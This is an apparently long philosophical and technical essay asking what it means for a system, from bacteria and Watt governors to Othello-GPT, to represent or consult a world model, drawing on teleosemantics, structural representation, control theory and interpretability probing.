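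*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) credits Jacqueline Harding with turning philosophical criteria for representation into hypotheses that researchers can test on a neural network. Her conditions are that a state carries information, that the system uses that information, and that the state could misrepresent. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to the third condition. On its account, information and use determine what a state means, and the possibility of error is a test of a theory of meaning. The disagreement makes little difference in practice, because a theory that can't account for error needs revision on either view.

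### Functions and consumers

Dretske repaired his account in 1986 by proposing that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state can keep this function even when it fails to indicate what it should, just as a heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. States acquire this function when evolution or learning recruits them because of what they indicate.

Dretske saw a difficulty with some ocean bacteria that die in oxygen-rich water. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen. But the magnets' function might instead be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still do correctly.

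Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory instead bases a representation's meaning on its consumer, the system that acts on it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the consumers are the other beavers, which dive for cover. The slap means danger because diving has helped beavers only when there was danger. Similarly, a small dark moving shape puts a frog into a visual state that makes it snap. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when food was there, so Millikan holds that the state means "food". If the frog snaps at an inedible pellet, the state is wrong. The state could even be wrong most of the time and still mean "food", as long as it was right often enough to be worth having. Dretske's strict notion of indication doesn't allow this.

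Critics reply that Millikan confuses what a state means with what is good for the animal. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu, some of which acquire a mutation that lets them detect and enjoy red. They climb a hill each dawn to see something red, and so avoid predators that hunt in the valley. The mutation spreads only because of this, so on Millikan's theory the kimu's internal state means "no predators here". But if someone planted a red flag among the predators, the kimu would run towards it. Millikan accepts that the state has this meaning, and distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it.

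A theory based on past selection also makes a state's meaning depend on its history. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, describes this as the controversial consequence of an approach that is otherwise good at explaining error. In a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and creates an exact copy of him. The copy has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so its brain states would have no functions and represent nothing. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, softens this by allowing functions to come from learning with feedback, or from helping an organism to persist, as well as from natural selection. The copy could then acquire representations once it began interacting with the world. This also matters for neural networks, which learn from feedback but have no evolutionary history.

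### Correspondences that a system exploits

A street map represents a town because the positions of its lines mirror the positions of the streets. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) defines a structural correspondence as a pairing of internal states with things in the world that preserves a pattern of relations among them. The standard example is the rat's hippocampus, where each "place cell" is most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places excite each other strongly, so the connections between cells mirror the layout of the places. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find a short path before the rat moves.

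Structural correspondences are too easy to find. Any ten pebbles of different weights, ordered by weight, correspond to the ten largest cities ordered by population. Most defenders of the structural criterion therefore add that the system must exploit the correspondence. According to a summary of the consensus by Jonny Lee and Daniel Calder, which Williams quotes, the system performs a task, the outcome depends on a component that structurally resembles things relevant to the task, and success depends on how close the resemblance is. Paweł Gładziejewski also requires that the system be able to use the component when the system isn't in contact with what the component represents, and that the system be able to detect its own errors.

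On the structural account, error is a mismatch between a structure and what the system applies it to, which Robert Cummins calls the target. A tourist who uses an accurate map of Lille to get around Lyon makes an error because the map doesn't match Lyon, the target. The account also explains success. A tourist with the right map reaches their destination because the map's structure resembles the town's.

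Facchin (2021), in *Structural Representations do not meet the job description challenge*, argues that some receptors meet all of Gładziejewski's conditions for structural representation, so if receptors are mere causal links, structural representations are too. Artiga (2026) doubts that any interpretation of the concept can play the theoretical role philosophers want it to. The problem is clearest in a simple device such as a thermostat. Its metal strip bends further as the room warms, so the strip's positions mirror the order of temperatures, and the heating works well only if the match is good. Someone who thinks the strip is only a switch needs to say what a map has that the strip lacks. The best answer is probably that a map lets its user work out something new from several of its parts together, such as a route no one has taken.

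Williams applies the structural criterion to language models. When researchers gave several models the names of colours, the similarities between the resulting patterns of activity roughly mirrored the similarities between the colours. This could be a coincidence. It could also happen because the activity mirrors how people use colour words, which mirrors the colours. In that case, the match with word use might be the only one that explains what the model writes. Williams concludes that models trained only on text could still represent the world, but that the correspondence alone doesn't show that they do.

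### Dealing with what is absent

Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, responded to researchers who wanted to explain intelligent behaviour without representations. They allowed that an animal following a scent may need none, because the scent itself can guide each step. But they called some problems "representation-hungry" because they involve things that are absent, imaginary or highly abstract, such as next week's weather or a route that no one has tried. Nothing in the surroundings can guide the behaviour directly, so it seems that something inside the system must stand in for the missing thing. The stand-in can be wrong, as when someone plans a route over a bridge that has since collapsed.

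Facchin (2026), in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, reports that earlier attempts to explain such behaviour without representations have not convinced those who believe in representations, and looks for a way to defuse the challenge instead of meeting it. The door example provides a more direct objection. The devices choose between outcomes of pushes that nobody has made yet, so their problem is representation-hungry, but the Table solves it by looking up an answer. "Representation-hungry" describes the problem, and a system with enough stored answers can solve such a problem without the kind of state that Clark and Toribio had in mind.

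Clark and Toribio's criterion is more useful as a test of particular states. Applied this way, it measures how much the system can do with a state when the thing the state concerns is absent. This is a matter of degree, and they themselves recommended replacing the sharp division between representational and non-representational systems with a continuum.

### Egan's deflationary account

In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Frances Egan rejects the search for a special relation between a state and what it represents. On her account, a computational theory explains a capacity by describing a mathematical function a system computes and how its physical parts compute it. The theory also uses facts about the system's normal environment to explain why computing that function leads to success. For example, an early stage of vision takes in light intensities and computes how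 fast they change across the image. In a normal environment, sharp changes tend to occur at the edges of objects.

Egan calls the claim that the resulting state "represents an edge" a gloss. The gloss connects the mathematics with the ability the scientist wants to explain, and it lets the scientist call some runs accurate and others mistaken, but the mechanism would work the same way without it. A scientist can say that the frog's state means "fly" when she is studying the frog's place in its habitat, "food" when she is studying its survival, or "small dark moving thing" when she is studying how its visual system works. The state can be mistaken only relative to the gloss she has chosen.

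Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, replies that uncertainty about exactly what the frog's state means doesn't show that it means nothing, or that we can choose its meaning. "Food" and "small dark moving thing" are both plausible, but "thunderstorm" is not. Orlandi also asks why the mathematical description fits the system so well, and suggests that the system may really be computing with states that have content. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's demand that content help to identify a state and not depend on scientists' interests. Heemskerk argues that content meets both conditions in a 2017 study of face recognition, because what the brain can discriminate and decode limits what its states could mean.

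Egan's account also relies on a fact about which function a system computes. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir challenges her with cases where the function is itself indeterminate. Consider a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. It computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if high voltage stands for "false". *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues instead that if the deflationists' arguments work, we should conclude that some thinking has no content at all.

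### Verdicts on the door devices

None of the stored items in the door devices varies while its device is working, so to ask what information they carry we have to compare devices. Suppose that a workshop measures many doors and makes a set of devices for each. The criteria then give these verdicts:

| Criterion | Calculator's 0.7 | List's 4 for five pushes | Table's "more than 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
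| Carries information about the door | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has a function for a consumer | Yes | Yes | Yes, but hard to tell from an instruction |
| Belongs to a correspondence that the device exploits | Yes, during the calculation | Doubtful | No |
| Usable for pushes nobody has made | For any number of pushes | For five pushes only | For one question only |
| Egan's account | Content is a gloss | Content is a gloss | Content is a gloss |

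The items carry different amounts of information. The stored 0.7 gives the door's opening probability as precisely as the workshop measured it. The List's 4 puts it between 0.686 and 0.871, and the Table entry shows only that it is at least 0.686. If someone had filled in the table by tossing coins, a correct entry would carry no information about the door, because the coin would have landed the same way whatever the door was like.

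Under Millikan's criterion, the consumer of the 0.7 is the part of the Calculator that computes the sum. Its picks are right when the stored number matches the door, so the number represents the opening probability and becomes false when someone oils the door. (The match only has to be close enough to give the same 55 answers, so the content is arguably "about 0.7".) This content also meets Ramsey's challenge, because after the oiling, the single false claim that a push works 70% of the time explains all twelve of the Calculator's wrong answers. Egan could correctly answer that the mismatch between the number and the door explains them just as well, without the word "false". But her explanation still has to compare the number with that particular fact about the door, and this comparison provides most of the explanation that realists want from content.

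A single stored number is a poor example of a structural correspondence because it has no parts that could be related to one another. The calculation is a better example. To answer $(5, 3)$, the Calculator calculates probabilities of about 0.002, 0.028, 0.132 and 0.309 for zero, one, two and three openings and adds them up. The proportions among these numbers match how often the four outcomes would occur if someone repeated the five pushes many times, and the answer depends on this match.

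The Table entry is at the other extreme. It has a function, and it is wrong if five pushes are unlikely to produce more than three openings. But the device only copies it to the output. Saying that the entry represents the result of five pushes adds nothing to saying that the device stores this answer for this question. The entry could just as well be an instruction to give that answer. Ward holds that such a directive state is a representation only if the system can decouple it from particular behaviours, and the entry produces only one behaviour.

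The List is harder to judge. Its 4 is not an answer, because the same number leads to "more than" for some questions and "at most" for others. The 4 also has a natural fact to represent, the median number of openings in five pushes. Yet the List can use it only for questions about five pushes. The ten numbers rise by about 0.7 per push, which matches the door's behaviour, but the device doesn't use this pattern because it never compares the numbers with one another.

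On balance, each of the ten numbers represents a fact about its own number of pushes, but no part of the List represents the one fact about the door that makes all ten right. A strict reader of Ramsey could call the numbers settings, like the notches on a toaster dial. This seems too harsh, because if the List is wrong about both $(5, 3)$ and $(5, 2)$, a false median for five pushes explains both mistakes.

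### Representing states and representing dynamics

A magnetic sensor on the door frame can turn on a light while the door is open. The sensor carries information about the door, has the function of doing so, and can give a wrong reading if someone leaves a magnet beside it. It therefore represents the door's current state by several of the criteria. But it contains no information about what a push would do, so it isn't part of a world model.

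A representation of the door's state has to change whenever the door opens or shuts, while a representation of its dynamics should stay the same when that happens and change when someone oils the hinges. The representation of dynamics also has to combine with a current state and a possible action to give a prediction.

Where a neural network represents its environment's dynamics may depend on whether those dynamics varied during training. If a network trains in a single environment with fixed dynamics, the transition probabilities never vary, so no pattern in its activity can correlate with them. Anything it has learned about them is more likely to be in its weights, which stay fixed while it runs. A network trained on doors that vary in stickiness could instead estimate each door's stickiness from recent pushes and carry the estimate in its activity. Researchers who only check whether activity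 correlates with the current state could find an accurate representation of states in either network without learning whether it represents the dynamics.

A representation can also fall between the two. The activity of a rat's place cells represents where the rat is, and the connections between those cells represent which places adjoin. Adjacency is partly about dynamics, because it limits where a step could lead, but it doesn't include probabilities. A rat could know the full layout of a house and still be wrong about how often the kitchen door sticks. Williams reports that language models can likewise encode the locations of landmarks and the dates of events, but a model may encode where Paris is without encoding the effects of any action.

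The List's 4 is about the results of actions, so if it represents anything, it represents something about dynamics. But it isn't an estimate of $P(\text{open} \mid \text{closed}, \text{push})$. An engineer can use the 4 to work out a range for this probability, but the List has no part that does this, and having one wouldn't improve its prediction of a single push.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a general reason to expect representations in networks that generalise well. It adapts an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they didn't correspond to real things. Likewise, a network's accurate predictions about new data would be a miracle if its activity corresponded to nothing in the world. This is a reasonable argument for some correspondence, but it doesn't show what the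 network's states correspond to. For example, the agent that turns a dial by subtraction has internal states for the position, the target and the difference between them. These are enough to explain its success, even though it has no internal state for where any other turn would have left the dial.

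## Robots and regulators that react without an obvious model

Like the agent that turns a dial by subtraction, some physical machines do their jobs well with very simple internal mechanisms. People who doubt that competence requires a world model often cite these machines. Several theorems, however, seem to show that anything that controls its surroundings well must have a model of them.

### Brooks's layered robots

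In the 1980s, a typical mobile robot built a map from its sensor readings, planned a route on the map and followed it. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) described a control system divided into layers that run at the same time. Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces one activity, such as avoiding obstacles, so the layers don't need to share a central model. A series of his robots worked unsupervised in ordinary offices.

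His first robot, Allen, had a ring of twelve sonar sensors that measured the distance to nearby objects once a second. The lowest layer kept Allen from hitting things. It treated each reading as a push away from the object, with a force that fell with the square of the distance, so a wall one metre away pushed four times as hard as one two metres away. The layer added up the pushes and, if the total was large enough, turned the robot away and drove it forward. It also stopped the robot if something was directly ahead.

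The next layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds it chose a random heading and combined a pull in that direction with the pushes from the obstacles. The top layer looked for distant open space and steered towards it. If an obstacle deflected the robot, this layer used a record of how far the robot had moved to correct its course.

Allen therefore stored only its heading, twelve distances that it replaced a second later and, while exploring, a destination and its recent movements. It had no map of the office that could go out of date. If someone put a chair in its way, the chair appeared in the next set of readings. Brooks concluded that a simple robot does better to use the world as its own model, which Richens and colleagues phrase as "the world is its own best model".

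Brooks's position was more moderate than his title, *Intelligence without Representation*. A historical review with the same title quotes his later complaint that critics took him to be advocating no representation at all. He rejected a central, general-purpose description of the world, but he allowed that a layer could extract the few aspects it needed. Allen's sonar readings seem to be representations of this modest kind. They carry information about obstacles, the lowest layer uses them for that reason, and they can be wrong. For example, when a smooth wall at an angle deflects the sound, the wall seems further away than it is.

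But the readings describe only where things are now. Nothing in the lowest layer predicts how they would change if the robot turned left. Brooks knew that moving away from an object makes a collision less likely, and he used this knowledge to choose the rule for adding up the pushes, so Allen could apply the rule without predicting anything.

### The Watt governor

A steam engine speeds up when its load gets lighter and slows down when it gets heavier. James Watt kept the speed steady with a device that millers already used in windmills. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball on the end. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. If it runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

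If the arms are light and hinged at the spindle, they settle at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical given by

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{l\,\Omega^2},$$

where $l$ is their length, $\Omega$ is the spindle's speed in radians per second and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With 30-centimetre arms, the angle is about 34 degrees at 60 turns a minute and 47 degrees at 66. A 10% increase in speed therefore moves the arms by 13 degrees, which is enough to work a valve.

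The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the governor does this without representing anything, and that cognition might work similarly. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor, which measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates the pressure change needed and the valve adjustment that would produce it, and then adjusts the valve. These calculations would require stored information about how the valve affects the pressure and how the pressure affects the speed. That information is part of the engine's transition function, and Watt's governor has no separate component that stores it.

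William Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), replied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. Van Gelder had pointed out that standard explanations of the governor contain no mention of representations, but Bechtel thinks they rely on the idea without the word. The flywheel's speed can't move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into something the linkage could use. To understand why the device works, one has to know that the angle stands in for the speed.

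Van Gelder also denied that the angle correlates properly with the speed. The arms take time to rise and fall, so the angle lags behind the speed whenever the speed is changing, and the valve responds to the angle even during this lag. Bechtel answered that a representation can be late or wrong, as most theories of representation allow. Van Gelder's deepest objection was that angle and speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he considered too subtle for the concept of representation to capture. Bechtel saw no conflict, because a state can stand in for something and also help to change it.

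Bechtel's replies are convincing if a representation is a state that some other part uses because of the information it carries. Someone who shares Ramsey's doubts about receptors could still call the arms just a link in a causal chain. But even if Bechtel is right, the arms represent only how fast the engine is turning now. They don't represent how much the engine would slow down if the valve closed a little further, so the governor would not have a world model whoever is right.

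### Catching a fly ball

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman noticed that a baseball outfielder can get to a high ball without predicting where it will land, which would take a mental model of the ball's flight.

Let $h$ be the ball's height above the fielder's eyes divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder, which is the tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up. Ignore air resistance, and suppose that the ball starts at eye level, returns to it after time $T$, and has horizontal speed $v$. For a fielder who stands exactly where the ball will come down,

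$$h = \frac{\tfrac12\, g\, t\,(T-t)}{v\,(T-t)} = \frac{g\,t}{2v}.$$

The factor $(T-t)$ cancels, so $h$ increases at a constant rate. For a ball that travels 40 metres in four seconds, the values of $h$ for fielders who stand still are:

| Fielder's position | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the landing point | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.47 |
| 5 m too close to the batter | 0.59 | 1.31 | 2.94 |
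| 5 m too far back | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

As *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* explains, if $h$ speeds up, the ball will fly over the fielder, and if it slows down, the ball will land in front. The fielder can therefore run backwards in the first case and forwards in the second, adjusting to keep $h$ rising steadily. This strategy, called optical acceleration cancellation, gets the fielder to the right place at the right time without predicting where that place is.

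Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, compared the theory that fielders run so that the ball's image rises at a steady speed with two alternatives, that they run so that the image moves in a straight line and that they predict the trajectory from a mental model. All three theories predict successful catches and similar running paths for ordinary balls, so the experimenters changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight to tell the theories apart. According to Brown Alumni Magazine's *How to Catch a Fly Ball* (2010), participants wore head-mounted displays and ran freely in a space 40 feet square while the researchers recorded the positions of their heads and gloves.

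The participants moved as optical acceleration cancellation predicts, and the results conflicted with both alternatives. Warren said in a Brown University article (2010) that the finding is contrary to popular theories that people have a model of the world and its physical laws in their heads. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite further evidence that fielders cancel optical acceleration even when a ball's path is far from a parabola.

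However, an agent that uses a model can produce the same behaviour. *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulated catcher with an internal model of the ball's flight and its own movement. At each step, the catcher plans a sequence of actions that should bring it close to the ball with little effort and uncertainty. It carries out only the first action, then looks again and replans. Its task came from an earlier experiment with people, in which the ball flew 15 metres in three seconds and the catcher started about six metres from the landing point.

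Although no one had programmed the catcher to follow a heuristic, $h$ rose in a nearly straight line. The catcher's behaviour also matched three other published catching heuristics about as closely as in the human experiments, even when all the distances were doubled. This happens because long-range predictions from a noisy model are little better than guesses, so the best plan is to keep watching the ball and reacting to it. When noise is low and the catcher's reaction time is long compared with the flight, the best policy relies more on prediction. If the ball is too fast to catch while running sideways or backwards, the simulated catcher turns its back on it and runs, which the heuristics can't explain.

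So a steadily rising $h$ is poor evidence about what produces a fielder's movements. Fink and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence because it changes the ball's flight. Its results count strongly against the idea that fielders predict the landing point once and run there. But a fielder who keeps replanning would also respond to a ball that changed course, though perhaps by a different path. Belousov and colleagues' result doesn't show that people plan their catches either, because people could have learned through practice a simple reactive rule that happens to be nearly optimal.

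More recent evidence favours prediction. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, varied gravity and the size of the ball by 10% in either direction in virtual reality. Their model combines what the fielder sees with stored values for gravity and the ball's size. When the ball first comes into view, the model estimates the remaining flight time as

$$T_c = \frac{2\,s\,\dot\gamma}{g\,\theta_b},$$

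where $s$ is the ball's physical size, $\theta_b$ is the angle it takes up in the fielder's view and $\dot\gamma$ is how fast its elevation angle is changing. If gravity is 10% stronger than the stored value, the estimate is 10% too long. A fielder who only cancels optical acceleration stores no value for gravity and has no such estimate to get wrong.

The predictive model was a good fit for the paths, movements and timing of the eleven participants in the analysis. The task may have encouraged prediction, because the ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight and participants had to press a button when they thought it had come down. But the analysis of their running direction used only the part of each run before the ball disappeared. Catchers may also have to judge whether they can catch the ball, and Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, found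 that people don't do this by cancelling its optical acceleration. A person could therefore follow a heuristic while running and still use a model for other decisions about the same ball.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator, in their setting, responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, in the sense of minimising its entropy. (By this standard, a heater that keeps a room reliably freezing is a good regulator.)

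They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. Its response is therefore a function of the state, which they counted as a model. This result is much weaker than the claim in their title. Suppose a thermostat controls two identical heaters and switches on one of them at random whenever the room is cold. It regulates the room as well as possible, but its response isn't a function of the room's state. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the proof covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", so it doesn't apply to this thermostat.

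The theorem's notion of a model is also weak. A list that pairs each state with a response counts as one, even if it contains nothing about how one state leads to another. The Table from the door example would count if its questions were the states.

### Integral control and the internal model principle

In 1976, the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a proof of a more demanding result, the internal model principle. Roughly, if a controller removes error completely despite a certain kind of outside disturbance, and still does so when the system's properties change slightly, it must contain a part whose dynamics match those of the disturbance.

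Suppose a room settles at the outdoor temperature plus $u$ degrees, where $u$ is the heater's setting, and the target is 21 °C. A proportional controller sets $u$ to four times the current shortfall. The room then settles at 18.8 °C when it is 10 °C outside, and at 16.8 °C when it is 0 °C outside. It never reaches the target, because the controller provides heat only while there is a shortfall. Watt's governor has the same limitation: under a heavier load, the engine settles at a slightly lower speed, because the valve stays further open only if the arms hang lower.

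An integral controller instead adds a small fraction of the shortfall to $u$ every minute, so $u$ stops changing only when the room is at 21 °C. The final value of $u$ is 11 when it is 10 °C outside and 21 when it is 0 °C outside. The controller has no outdoor thermometer, but once the room has settled, anyone can work out the outdoor temperature by subtracting $u$ from 21.

The internal model here is the part that stores $u$. When there is no error, $u$ stays the same, just as a constant outdoor temperature does. If the outdoor temperature rose and fell in a regular daily wave, the integral controller's correction would always lag it a little. To remove the error completely, the controller would need a part that could oscillate with a period of 24 hours.

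This is a fact about the controller's internal structure, but the model covers only how the disturbance changes over time, not how the heater affects the room. The same controller would work with a somewhat stronger heater, although $u$ would settle at a different value.

### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Virgo and colleagues proved a version of the good regulator theorem that covers every good regulator in a setting with discrete time and no randomness. They describe an agent by its internal state, the action it takes in each state, and how the state changes in response to a sensor reading. An observer chooses which pairs (agent's state, environment's state) count as good, and the agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set $R$ of good pairs that the system never leaves once inside.

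The observer can then interpret the agent in state $x$ as believing that the environment is in one of the states that $R$ pairs with $x$:

$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y)\in R\,\}.$$

The theorem states that these beliefs always update consistently. After each action and sensor reading, the new beliefs include every state of the environment that the old beliefs, the action and the reading leave possible. They may include more, because the agent is allowed to forget.

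Suppose a thermostat has two internal states, "on" and "off". The room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when the heater is off. The sensor reads "cold" at 20 °C or below, "hot" at 24 °C or above, and "middle" in between. "Cold" switches the thermostat on, "hot" switches it off, and "middle" leaves it as it is. The good range is 19 to 25 °C. If the thermostat starts in the "on" state at 20 °C, the room warms to 24 °C, cools to 20 °C and repeats the cycle indefinitely.

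The pairs in this cycle form a suitable set $R$. The observer can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at 20, 21, 22 or 23 °C when it is on, and at 21, 22, 23 or 24 °C when it is off. After another minute of heating, the "on" belief becomes 21 to 24 °C. If the sensor then reads "hot", only 24 °C is possible, and the thermostat switches to "off", whose belief includes 24 °C. If the sensor reads "middle", the temperature must be 21, 22 or 23 °C, but the thermostat stays on and its belief again includes 20 °C. The theorem permits this loss of information.

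The observer could have chosen a larger $R$ that includes every starting point from which the room stays in the good range. The "on" belief would then be 19 to 24 °C for the same thermostat. The observer also supplies the model that links one belief to the next. If someone installs a heater that warms the room by two degrees a minute, the same thermostat still keeps the room in the good range, and the theorem now lets the observer interpret it as having a model in which heating adds two degrees, even though the thermostat contains no heating rate.

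Virgo and colleagues hold that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent, though they agree with Dennett that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. They also accept that some models are trivial. A doorstop does its job with a single internal state, so the theorem attributes to it one unchanging belief, however complicated the door's surroundings are. A detective, by contrast, rules out suspects as evidence comes in, so the beliefs the theorem attributes to her would probably reflect what she knows. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that engineers should always build a model before building a regulator.

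Their theorem also can't do the job of the recovery theorem, because an observer has to know the environment before applying it.

### Verdicts on the four claims

The recovery theorem doesn't apply to these machines, because it assumes competence at many goals, including goals with several steps. Watt's governor has only one goal, and Allen isn't given any. A thermostat with a dial has a goal for each temperature, but no setting makes it choose between two uncertain outcomes, and the recovery procedure relies on such choices. So these machines aren't counterexamples, and the theorem gives no reason to look for a world model inside them.

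An outsider who knows that one of these machines works can still infer a little about its environment. For example, the governor closes the valve when the engine is too fast, so closing the valve must slow the engine down. In the table below, each cell gives the most that the machine's behaviour or internal states support:

| Machine | Recoverable | Decodable | Represented | Consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
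| Allen | Moving away prevents collisions | Nearby obstacles | Nearby obstacles | Obstacles, no dynamics |
| Watt governor | Closing the valve slows the engine | Engine speed | Engine speed, if Bechtel is right | Speed, no dynamics |
| Fielder who only cancels optical acceleration | Running back slows the rise of $h$ | Acceleration of $h$ | Acceleration of $h$ | Acceleration of $h$, no ball dynamics |
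| Integral controller | More heat warms the room | Outdoor temperature, once settled | Outdoor temperature, arguably as constant | The same |
| Two-state thermostat | The heater warms the room | A rough range of temperatures | Very little | Last extreme reading, no dynamics |

The integral controller comes closest to using a world model, since the way it stores $u$ matches how the outdoor temperature behaves. Real outfielders are harder to classify than the one in the table. They are competent at many goals besides catching, so someone might be able to recover a good model of moving objects from their choices as a whole. They could still chase a fly ball without using that model.

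## When an agent consults its model

An outfielder may have a model of how balls move, but she consults it only if she uses it to decide where to run. To say that an artificial agent consults a model is to make four claims about it:

- Some internal component carries information about the environment.
- The agent's action causally depends on that component.
- The dependence matches the environment. If someone sets the component to the value it would have in a different environment, the action changes to one that would suit that environment.
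- The same component serves many goals.

Suppose someone sticks a label reading "0.7" on the Table's case. The label carries information about the sticky door, but the Table's answers don't depend on the label. They do depend on the power supply, but not in a way that matches how the door behaves.

A single entry in the Table meets every condition except the last. Changing the entry for $(5, 3)$ to "at most 3", for example, gives the right answer for a door that opens less than 68.6% of the time, but the entry serves only one goal. The last condition is a matter of degree. The List's numbers meet it better than the Table's entries do, but less fully than the Calculator's 0.7.

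### States, predictions and comparisons

A robot that has to get through the sticky door is using a tracked state if it keeps track of whether the door is open and pushes only when it is closed. If it also predicts that it will need 1.43 pushes on average, and sets off early enough to arrive on time, it is using a prediction. If it predicts how long the side entrance would take as well, and chooses the faster way in, it is comparing predictions across actions, which is planning. Only a robot that uses predictions consults a world model in the strict sense.

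Each of these abilities needs its own experiment. To test for a tracked state, an engineer can change the robot's record from "closed" to "open" and see whether it drives forward without pushing. To test for a prediction, the engineer can leave that record alone and change the stored probability from 0.7 to 0.35. The robot should now expect to need about 2.86 pushes and set off earlier. To test for a comparison, the engineer has to change the prediction for the option that the robot rejected. If the robot uses the sticky door because the side entrance would take longer, lowering the predicted time for the side entrance should make it switch. (Researchers have looked for this kind of look-ahead in networks that play Sokoban and chess, as Jenner, Kapur and colleagues did in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.)

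An agent can have access to a model without consulting it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that language models rarely queried a separate world model for predictions when they could. On agent tasks, most language models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average when they had access to the world model.

### A computation that passes through a model

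Li and colleagues give part of this idea a mathematical form. A network computes a function $f$ from inputs $X$ to outputs $Y$, and an observation function $\alpha$, such as a camera, turns the state of the world $W$ into an input. Cutting the network at some layer splits $f$ into $f_1$, which computes that layer's activity $Z$ from the input, and $f_2$, which computes the output from $Z$. The layer contains a world model $M$ if there are two simple functions, $\varphi_1$ from the world to $M$ and $g$ from the layer to $M$, such that for every state of the world $w$

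$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi_1(w).$$

For their robot vacuum cleaner, $\varphi_1$ maps the real living room to the robot's position on a floor plan, and $g$ maps the network's activity to a position. The equation requires the two positions to agree at least approximately.

A model is *learned* if no comparably simple function could read it directly from the input. This excludes cases where the network only passes on what it received. For example, word co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear model of some geography, so finding geography inside a network that takes those statistics as input would show little. A model is *emergent* if no comparably simple function could read it from the output. This excludes information the network was trained to report, such as whether a review is positive, which we would expect to find in its internal states.

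A model is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output that varies. Let $h$ extract this aspect from the output. There must then be a function $\varphi_2$ such that

$$h(f_2(z)) = \varphi_2(g(z)).$$

Li and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts the next character in Amazon reviews. In 2017 researchers found a neuron in it whose activity tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote positive text when they fixed the neuron at one and negative text when they fixed it at zero. The neuron determined the sentiment of the text but usually not the next character. Li and colleagues call a model causally complete if it determines the whole output, and they expect causal completeness only in simple artificial tasks.

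They also imagine a layer with two parts, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, in which $Z_1$ contains a world model but the rest of the network reads only $Z_2$. Suppose $Z_1$ is a single number that equals 1 when a robot's magnetic sensor detects an open door, and $Z_2$ is a single number that equals 1 when its camera detects light through the doorway. The robot drives forward whenever $Z_2 = 1$. A probe on $Z_1$ can recover the door's state perfectly, even though $Z_1$ has no effect on what the robot does.

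As long as light comes through every open door and no closed one, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are always equal. So $z_1$ also predicts the robot's movements perfectly, and the causal equation holds on all ordinary inputs. The difference appears only if someone creates a combination that never normally occurs, such as $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, in which case the robot stays where it is. Li and colleagues therefore suggest checking the equation on internal states that ordinary inputs don't produce.

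"What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a 'World Model'?" leaves the effects of actions to future work, so a network could meet all its conditions for a world model just by tracking a state. The best-known experiment on internal world models, which studied a network trained to predict Othello moves, has the same limit.

### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

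Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on lists of moves from 20 million random games of Othello. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when they removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move of the four possible.

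They then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, but nonlinear probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Nonlinear probes were wrong about 26% of the time on a network with random weights, so training had made the board much easier to read. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe might compute the board on its own rather than read it from the network.

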